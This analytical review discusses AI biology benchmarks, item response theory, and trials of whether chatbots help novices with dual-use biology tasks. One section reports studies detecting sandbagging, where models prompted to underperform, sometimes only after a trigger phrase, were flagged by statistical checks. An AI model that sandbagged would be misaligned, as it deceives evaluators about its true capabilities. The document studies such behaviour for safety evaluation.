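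### Saturated biology tests

All five members of the team had also worked on an earlier RAND report, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (Dev, Teague and colleagues, 2025), which compared leading models across biology benchmarks. In both that report and Justen's study, leading models scored close to or above expert level in areas such as molecular biology, genetics and cloning. Comparisons with experts become less useful once models surpass them, because two successive models can both outperform experts and still differ a good deal. Justen ran every benchmark ten times per model, which averages out variation in each model's answers but doesn't make the questions harder.

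Saturation is common outside biology too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer. Expert curation helped benchmarks last longer. Whether the test data were public made no clear difference, so contamination is probably not the main reason that tests saturate.

A test can also run out of useful questions before scores reach 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores over time and estimates ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. Errors in the answer keys may explain part of the shortfall. Grok's scores on WMDP's biology questions and the best scores on VCT may also have levelled off near ceilings below 100%.

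SecureBio has added tests in which models carry out tasks on a computer instead of answering questions. One pre-release model beat the experts on all of SecureBio's written tests but did no better than other leading models on ABC-Bench, a set of biosecurity-related computer tasks.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory gives each model an ability *t*, and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is

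P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises towards 100% for more able models and falls towards zero for less able ones. The question's discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises. The table applies the formula to four questions and two models, with abilities of 1 and 2.

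| Question | a | b | Weaker model, t = 1 (%) | Stronger model, t = 2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | −2 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1.5 | 2 | 18.2 | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| Very hard | 1.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Hard, low discrimination | 0.3 | 2 | 42.6 | 50.0 | 7.4 |

The easy question separates the models by about 1 point and the hard one by about 32. The very hard question is no more useful than the easy one, because both models nearly always fail it. Low discrimination also makes a question less useful and can be a sign of a fault. For example, if the answer key is wrong, stronger models will do no better on the question than weaker ones.

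If a benchmark has 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, the weaker model will average 90.8% and the stronger one 94.8%. With 100 questions, the usual margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so a reader would reasonably attribute the gap to chance. If all 100 questions were like the hard one, the scores would be 18% and 50%, with a margin of about 12 points. The easy questions therefore shrink the gap between the same two models from 32 points to 4.

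A question's information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the question helps to estimate a model's ability. It is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. For a model with an ability of 1.5, halfway between the two in the table, the hard question gives about 42 times as much information as the easy one.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions narrows the gaps. If both models guess among four options whenever they don't know the answer, the gap on the hard question shrinks from 32 points to 24.

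The software estimates the values of *t*, *a* and *b* that best fit a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. Analysts usually set the scale so that the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. An ability of 2 therefore means two standard deviations above the average of the models in the study. The same model would get a lower number in a study with stronger models.

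The estimates can also be unstable. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, but benchmarks usually have far more questions than models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human data for which statisticians developed the standard methods.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how serious the problem is in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 models and is the largest analysis of its kind on safety benchmarks. They split the models randomly into two halves, used one half to find the 25 most discriminating questions, and checked those questions on the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, or 68% when the team added assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards more ordinary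 values. A list of a benchmark's most informative questions can therefore depend heavily on which models the analysts included.

### The informative questions in WMDP

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, using answers from 29 models. Most questions separated the models only weakly, while a few did so sharply. This discrimination varied more, relative to its average, on WMDP than on the other five benchmarks they studied.

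RAND also tried choosing questions adaptively, giving each model the questions most informative about its ability. On WMDP, 78 questions chosen this way ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Choosing 78 questions at random gave 0.86, so adaptive selection improved the ranking only slightly, even though a few questions may provide most of the information.

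Spagliardi and colleagues treat hazardous knowledge as unsafe, so they count a correct answer as a failure, and the model with the least hazardous knowledge has the highest "safety ability." If they had counted correct answers as successes, the difficulty ratings would have been reversed, but the same questions would have been informative, because the calculation uses only the pattern of answers. The analyst decides whether to call the result safety, biological knowledge or something else.

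There is a serious possibility that some WMDP questions separate models by how well they exploit clues in the answer options, rather than by what they know. A question will also look informative if only models with formatting problems, such as Llama 4 Scout in SciTrust 2.0, get it wrong.

Spagliardi and colleagues caution that the estimates for each question depend on which models were tested. A question that separated the models of 2024 may provide no information about those of late 2026.

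### What easy questions are still good for

Saturated questions can still show that a small model, or one trained on filtered data, lacks knowledge that leading models have. They can also show that a strong model isn't performing normally. The stronger model in the table has about a 0.25% chance of missing any one easy question, and about a 0.15% chance of missing three or more out of 90. If it misses that many, the testers should look for refusals, formatting errors or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

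Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this kind of check on HarmBench, which SciTrust 2.0 also used. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then calculated how unlikely each model's pattern of responses was, given its estimated ability. The check flagged 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour for only one category of harm, and 97% of runs in which it did so only after a trigger phrase. It also flagged 10% of normal models, a rate the team chose in advance.

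When models became more cautious on every request, the check caught only 35% of runs, because their results looked like those of an ordinary model with a different level of ability. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84%. These models were following a prompt, and a model trained to hide its abilities might be harder to catch.

This matters for dual-use tests because all their questions may be sensitive. A model that underperformed on sensitive biology would then underperform throughout the test, which is the hardest pattern to detect from the answers alone. Mixing in ordinary biology questions of similar difficulty would probably help reveal this.

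### From difficult tasks to real-world risk

Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks, as we would expect from any general improvement in models that already pass the easy ones. This follows from the formula, whatever the subject. More interestingly, Ellison and colleagues say that these tasks are also theorised to matter for risk.

However, test writers have made many risk-relevant questions hard on purpose, as SecureBio did when it removed questions from VCT whose answers could be found by searching. If the hard questions in a collection are mostly the risk-relevant ones, a model that improved equally at all hard biology would still show its largest gains on risk-relevant tasks.

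Comparing models' gains on risk-relevant tasks with their gains on ordinary biology tasks of the same difficulty could separate general improvement from other causes. If new models gained more on the risk-relevant tasks, something beyond general improvement would be responsible, perhaps training on more laboratory material. If they gained equally on both, they might still be more dangerous than before, since general improvement can also help with harmful work. But in that case we would learn little from the dual-use benchmark that we couldn't learn from a hard general biology test.

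The main reason to think such tasks matter is the judgement of the experts who write tests like WMDP and VCT. Their judgement is reasonable evidence that someone trying to cause harm would need some of the same knowledge, but not that a model's success on the tasks changes what that person can achieve. A direct test would give one group a model that passes the tasks and a similar group a model that fails them, then compare how far each group gets on safe work that requires the same skills.

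More statistics on the answers can't replace such a test. The Stanford AIMS Lab counts an evaluation as valid only if differences in the ability it is meant to measure cause the differences in scores. Its example of a failure is a coding benchmark whose scores are real and reproducible but come from memorised problems. Many causes can produce the same table of answers, and the table alone isn't enough to identify the right one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly argues that tests of practical laboratory skill leave out so many real-world complications that nobody can be sure what their saturation implies for biological risk.

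*Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers publish results for individual questions, which would let outside researchers check the statistics. For hazardous subjects, developers could release a table showing which questions each model answered correctly, without the questions themselves. Researchers could then rerun the analysis, but they couldn't judge whether the most informative questions have much to do with risk.

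### One general ability?

A dual-use biology score would mostly duplicate the information in other test scores if a single general ability explained nearly all the differences between models. The matching rankings of models on WMDP and MMLU give some reason to suspect that it does. In a post about their work, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also point to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale using about 40 benchmarks.

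The team's own analysis looked for a general ability behind models' scores on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks contain 5,255 questions and requests in total, and they test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. None tests biological knowledge. The team first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete scores, it then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations among the eight benchmarks.

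A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variance between models. It fitted the data poorly, with a misfit score of 0.32 on a measure where values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. Two abilities explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The team calls the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but describes these names as summaries of the pattern, not validated constructs. The evidence against a single ability is stronger than the evidence for exactly three, since some of the team's criteria favoured two.

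Strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated in these models, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two factors. The benchmarks also reward different behavior. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, which lowered their scores on the over-refusal test. An average over all eight benchmarks would partly cancel out these differences.

The 47% figure comes from a study of refusals and truthfulness, so it is a poor guide to biology scores. How readily a model refuses depends heavily on its developer's choices, whereas more training data and better reasoning probably raise scores on most knowledge tests at once. A general ability may well explain much more than half of the differences between models' biology scores, although this study can't confirm that.

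Even a single benchmark can measure several abilities. Ai2, a research institute, built a tool called BenchMIRT to separate them. In a benchmark of attempts to get round safeguards, it linked the harmful prompts more closely to safety and the harmless ones more closely to general reasoning. A similar analysis of a dual-use biology test might show which questions provide information that a general science score doesn't.

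The result would depend on the models and tests included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and models so far apart in age will rank in much the same order on almost any test, which makes a general ability look strong. Saturation makes it look weaker, because when tests become too easy, the differences between models' scores shrink and chance accounts for more of the variation. If the true scores of current models have a standard deviation of 1 point and chance error has the same standard deviation, half of the variance in measured scores is noise, and two tests of exactly the same ability will correlate at only about 0.5. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that the models' abilities had become more specialised.

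## A trial of novices answering biology questions with and without AI

Measuring uplift requires an experiment in which some people have a model and others don't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes one that used eight sets of tasks, including questions from VCT, HPCT and LAB-Bench. Most of the team came from Scale AI and SecureBio. "In silico" means that participants did all the work on a computer.

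### Two groups of novices

Ten people with little or no science background, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology, answered questions from six of the benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether one group was more capable than another.

The other two benchmarks involved longer coding tasks. The team recruited 47 people for these tasks who had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python but were novices in biology. Most did a single task, and the team randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI.

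People in the AI condition could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. People in the control condition could search the web with AI summaries switched off.

Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT or HPCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task, which gave them time to ask follow-up questions and change their minds. Every half hour they submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it.

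### Scores with and without AI

Novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table shows four results, including the exception, Long-Form Virology.

| Test | Without AI (%) | With AI (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| HPCT | 10.4 | 41.3 | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench (one of three tasks) | 16.7 | 77.8 | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | −4.8 | 0.9 |

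The ratio of scores with AI to scores without it was higher on VCT than on HPCT, but the difference between the scores was larger on HPCT. The VCT ratio is so high mainly because the control group got only 5.1% of its answers right. Two people answered each of the 60 VCT questions in the trial. If one person in each pair had AI, 5.1% is about three correct answers, and two more would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to 3.3 but reduced the difference by only 3 percentage points.

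Over all the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is

OR = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the accuracy with AI and p₀ the accuracy without it. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with AI got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. Starting from 5%, the two ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of 12% and 27%. If the control group had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81%, or only 1.6 times as many correct answers.

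Even the low end of that interval is a substantial gain, but on the adjusted figures, novices with AI still got more than 80% of the questions wrong.

SecureBio removed questions from VCT that non-experts could answer with a web search. The control group were non-experts with web access, so this also partly explains their low score of 5.1%, which is not far above the roughly 3% expected from marking five-statement questions at random. The trial would probably have found less uplift on an ordinary mix of laboratory problems.

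Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts, took the longest of the tests. Zhang and colleagues think AI made no clear difference on it because they had given every participant the key research paper. If so, much of the models' value on the other tests may have come from finding the relevant science, and novices who already have the right source would gain less from AI. But only 15 people did the exercise, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

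The ABC-Bench result also rests on only fifteen people per task. The scores of 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it match seven successes among nine people and one among six. If the task was scored pass or fail, that difference is barely statistically significant, and one more success in the control group would have made it insignificant. Both groups scored zero on another of the three tasks.

### Novices against experts

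Novices with AI scored higher than the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. They scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on HPCT, compared with 31.0%. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which covers basic laboratory techniques, they scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

These gaps are much less certain than the gap between novices with and without AI. The margin of error on the novices' score is 11 points for VCT, with about 60 answers, and 15 points for HPCT, with about 40. Neither lead would be statistically significant on its own, and neither would the loss on MBCT.

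The experts also had less time, 15 to 30 minutes per question, and they worked without AI. Experts with the same models might have stayed well ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that AI makes expertise unnecessary.

### Models alone and novices using them

On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone outscored the novices who had access to models. It scored 49.2% on MBCT, compared with the novices' 25.3%, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with their 42.2%. On VCT, o3 had scored 43.8% when SecureBio gave it the full test, while novices who could consult o3 scored 27.7% on the portion they were given.

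This makes it risky to use a benchmark score to predict what a user will achieve. On MBCT, the best model outscored the experts by nearly 17 points, but novices with such models finished 7 points behind the experts.

There is also no standard ratio for converting a model's score into a user's score. Novices using AI reached about half of the best model's score on MBCT and 70% of it on LAB-Bench. On HPCT they scored 41.3%, about the same as the 41.1% average for the models alone. An average is easier to match than the best score because it includes weaker models and perhaps some that refused to answer, as Claude Opus 4 usually did when SecureBio tested it on HPCT.

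The clearest case of novices with AI outscoring the best model alone was on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where they scored 27.8% and the model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended tasks. The evidence is thin because the trial used only 18 of these questions. The novices' score is equivalent to five correct answers, and four would have put them about level with the best model. A few participants had also found questions from this benchmark posted in full online.

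Part of the loss on the other tests is probably due to the choice of model. Novices had to decide which model to consult and sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas an analyst can pick the best model after seeing the scores.

Novices also had trouble judging the answers they got. The team used a language model to classify participants' written notes. By that count, 83% of those with AI tried to check what a model told them, and 52% expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust. Zhang and colleagues report that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some novices may have rejected correct answers. But people may also defer more readily when the models agree, and the models may agree more often on easier questions.

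The confidence ratings suggest that AI improved the novices' answers more than their ability to judge whether those answers were right. When novices said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. Outside a trial there is no answer key, so a novice who is usually wrong even when certain would waste a good deal of effort.

However, a benchmark score isn't an upper limit on what a user can get from a model. Someone who copies a complete question into the best model and accepts its reply should score about as well as the model did on the benchmark, because testers produce the benchmark score in roughly the same way. About 80% of the participants with AI asked a model for a direct answer at some point. The gap on written questions should shrink if people learn to rely on models more or to choose better ones.

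The gap could also be wider on real problems than in this trial, because novices would have to write the questions themselves. Scale AI concludes more generally that risk depends on how well people can use a model as well as on the model's capability.

### How far the result can be trusted

Ten people supplied the answers on six of the eight benchmarks. They produced a few hundred answers between them, but another ten people might use the models quite differently. Some participants, though novices in biology, had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so the results may overstate how much the same tools would help a typical beginner.

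Participants also knew whether they had AI, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. Most people answering the written questions were staff who earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. That removed a motive for cheating, but it also meant that people without AI lost nothing by giving up early. Control participants' scores hardly changed during a task, while scores with AI rose on most of the benchmarks. The flat scores might reflect lower effort or, equally, the difficulty of the material. One control participant, writing about an HPCT question, complained that "the resources available to me were far too complex for me to understand".

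Two other problems seem smaller. Some LAB-Bench questions were online as well, and the team asked participants not to look at the answers. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the trial and became available to participants, but only 11% used it, and the team found no significant effect on the results.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards, but this finding is weaker than it first appears. The figure is the share whose notes didn't mention such difficulty, and people don't write down every refusal. The percentages in this part of the study also fit counts out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so they are probably not percentages of people. The same classification recorded refusals by a language model in 22% of the control group's notes, although that group had no language model. Novices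 evidently got plenty of help with these questions, but many of the questions concern standard laboratory techniques, so their success is weak evidence of how models would respond to openly harmful requests.

The trial's outcome is itself a benchmark score. It shows that people can get biology answers out of models and pass some of them on. Participants could do this without understanding the answers, and one wrote of mostly finding answers rather than learning the principles behind them. Of the four links between a model's knowledge and a result in the world, the trial gives good evidence about the second, getting the answer out of the model, and partial evidence about the third, telling right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't test the fourth, putting the answer into practice.

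Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be making expertise and tacit knowledge less of a barrier to weapons development, though they also call the effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, interprets the trial more narrowly, as a measure of retrieving knowledge, reasoning and designing protocols. The narrower reading seems better, especially because *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) warns that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help in a laboratory.

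The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Current models score higher on VCT, so novices using them would probably score higher too, though nobody can say by how much.

### Two earlier trials of written plans

Two trials published in January 2024 had asked people to write plans or instructions rather than answer benchmark questions, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

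In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of an adversary. Fifteen three-person teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a fictional scenario. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eleven also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023.

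Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). RAND combined the two ratings, B and O, into a viability score by taking their geometric mean:

V = √(B × O)

A plan rated 8 and 2 therefore gets 4, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other, which makes sense when both are necessary.

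Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference in viability between teams with and without a model, and concluded that models of the time could not assist with such planning. That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of four teams with eleven. A simple comparison of groups that small reaches significance only if their averages differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, so it would usually miss a moderate benefit. Walsh (2024) made a similar complaint about both trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

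The make-up of a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. After noticing that other teams were struggling with the models' safeguards, RAND added one team of people who had a lot of experience with language models. According to Walsh, this team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. But it was only one team, and its members were also good at reading academic papers, so their skill with models may not explain the higher score.

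OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial in which people worked individually. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, whom OpenAI calls students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks in a session of up to five hours, and specialists from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

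Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, while the students spent some of their time dealing with refusals, so the difference may not mean that experts gain more from AI. OpenAI also warns against comparing the two groups, because the students turned out to be more experienced than intended.

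Whether these gains count as statistically significant depends on whether the threshold is corrected for the number of tests. OpenAI tested many differences at once, which makes it more likely that one of them will look significant by chance. It therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With two groups, five tasks and five measures, there would be 50 tests and the threshold would be 0.001. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that total accuracy, tested alone without the correction, would have shown a significant difference. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction for that reason.

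OpenAI points out that such corrections are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may be worse. It describes the result as at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. That summary is fair, and more accurate than treating a result that isn't significant as proof of no effect.

The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later ones, so someone who got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. But people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers, which may have raised their scores for completeness without reflecting better understanding.

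The much larger effect in 2026 may come from better models, but the trials differ in too many other ways to show this. Participants in the earlier trials had more relevant training, so the control groups could draw on more knowledge of their own. Those participants also had to decide what a good answer should contain, while the 2026 novices mostly had to choose among statements an expert had written. Separating the effect of better models from the effect of the different task would require repeating one of the 2024 designs with current models and many more participants.

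## A trial of novices in a real laboratory

The participants in all these trials worked at a computer, so the results don't show whether a model's advice helps someone do physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of that question in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports that people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than people without it.

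### Eight weeks at the bench

Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core series of tasks, a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

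The laboratory had all the necessary equipment but no instructions for the experiments. Participants received only a goal for each task. They had to work out a method and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI (77). The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so safeguards were probably less of an obstacle than in the 2024 trials. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The internet-only group's computers blocked AI tools, and only four of its members reported using any.

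The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team registered its main outcome before the trial began, and its analysis plan before the analysts knew who had used AI. The trial had five tasks, many intermediate steps and several ways of counting, so a team that chose its outcome afterwards could probably have found one on which AI seemed to help.

### Five completions against four

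The table shows the share of each group that succeeded at each task. Some of the figures come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

| Task | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture | 55.3 | 68.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 |
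| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759). The trial therefore found no evidence that AI raised the completion rate, but it could easily have missed an effect because very few people in either group succeeded.

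With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for a significant result. The team had expected much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that groups of about 75 would detect 90% of the time. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant nine or ten completions with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completions to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

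The result does count against a very large effect. If 4 of 77 people succeed, the true rate for similar people with the same models is plausibly between 2% and 13%, far below the 40.4% in the plan.

Active Site explains the low numbers by saying that the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances of completing each task. This assumes that success on each task is independent, but the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. In the internet group, 18% managed cloning and 12% managed virus production. If those successes had been independent, about 2% of the group, or fewer than two people, would have managed both. Five people managed both, and cell culture as well. A few able participants therefore decided the main comparison, and the result could have been reversed if random assignment had put one or two of them in the other group.

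### Signs of a smaller benefit

Enough people succeeded at cell culture for a more informative comparison. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, with a P-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). However, the team did not correct for testing four tasks separately, because it considered each a distinct skill. It also tested only for a benefit, which gives a P-value about half as large as testing for a difference in either direction. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so AI probably helped with cell culture, but the evidence is weaker than the P-value of 0.025 suggests.

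To measure partial progress, the team divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reached the fourth step of a task had also passed the first three, and an early lead tends to persist. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI improved progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

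After the trial, the team also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in one model, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes a moderate reduction in success as well as a large increase. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, which, applied to the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, would mean only one or two more completions in a group of this size.

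In a longer trial, some of the AI group's extra steps might have led to completed tasks, particularly on RNA measurement, which opened only at session 23. The results can't show how many would have.

### How participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a model things that a novice wouldn't know to describe. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, but this is only weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help, because the estimate is imprecise and people who are stuck may ask more questions.

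In exit surveys, both groups cited YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource. The team suggests that people learn some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging the cells' health by eye, more easily from a demonstration than from text. That seems right, but the survey counted each model separately, so YouTube's lead over any single model doesn't show that participants found it more useful than all the models together.

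Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI group's loss of confidence probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

### Wrong advice on cloning

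Cloning was the only task on which the AI group had the lower success rate. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The models often got this wrong. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no quicker to request the right materials.

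The original analysis made this look like a minor problem. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the team judged that 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which suggested that most people failed because they lacked practical skill.

In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, revised that account using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of all 56 participants but 41% of the 29 with a workable plan.

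If all 60 people who requested materials had found a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who actually succeeded. The estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. Even so, wrong advice could have hidden a substantial benefit on this task.

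Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the important mistakes. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. The 17 people who failed despite a workable plan are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because better planning advice would not have been enough for them.

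### Why the benchmark scores didn't carry over

Active Site chose the models for their high scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and questions about planning DNA cloning. One of them, o3, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on VCT. In the computer-based trial, novices with similar models got about three and a half times as many answers right as novices without them. In the laboratory, the best estimate of the benefit was much smaller, and the benefit was least apparent in cloning, where some models had matched or outscored experts on written tests.

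Many specialists had expected more novices to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast, made before they knew the results, was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. They seem to have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

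A lack of physical skill is the most familiar explanation for the gap between the benchmarks and the laboratory. It fits the popularity of video and the failures among people with workable plans. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which people often assume requires a mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because they think basic laboratory skills could be enough for misuse. The cell culture result supports their view that some beginners can learn such skills quickly, but the rarity of full completions shows that learning several in eight weeks is much harder.

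Participants had to write their own questions, so they may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. The unused image uploads and the older models' trouble with poor prompts both suggest this. This problem is hard to separate from the models' unreliability, because a model that gave a wrong answer might have answered correctly if the participant had supplied more context.

The evidence suggests that wrong advice, partly brought on by poor prompts, was a major cause in cloning. The notebooks document it directly, and it arose before physical skill came into play. Too few people completed the whole core sequence for the trial to detect a moderate benefit, but that doesn't explain why so few people with AI succeeded. The trial lacks comparable evidence on how often wrong advice held people back in the other tasks, so physical skill may have mattered more there.

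The trial's conditions also differed from those facing someone who intends harm. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make real work harder. But they also couldn't study after hours or ask a person for help, and they had only eight weeks. These differences affect both groups' chances of success, and nobody knows whether they make the measured benefit of AI too high or too low.

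Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems reasonable after one trial that was too small to measure its main outcome precisely.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier and much smaller study had results slightly more favorable to AI, but they aren't conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. The work took about three days, and each person could try twice.

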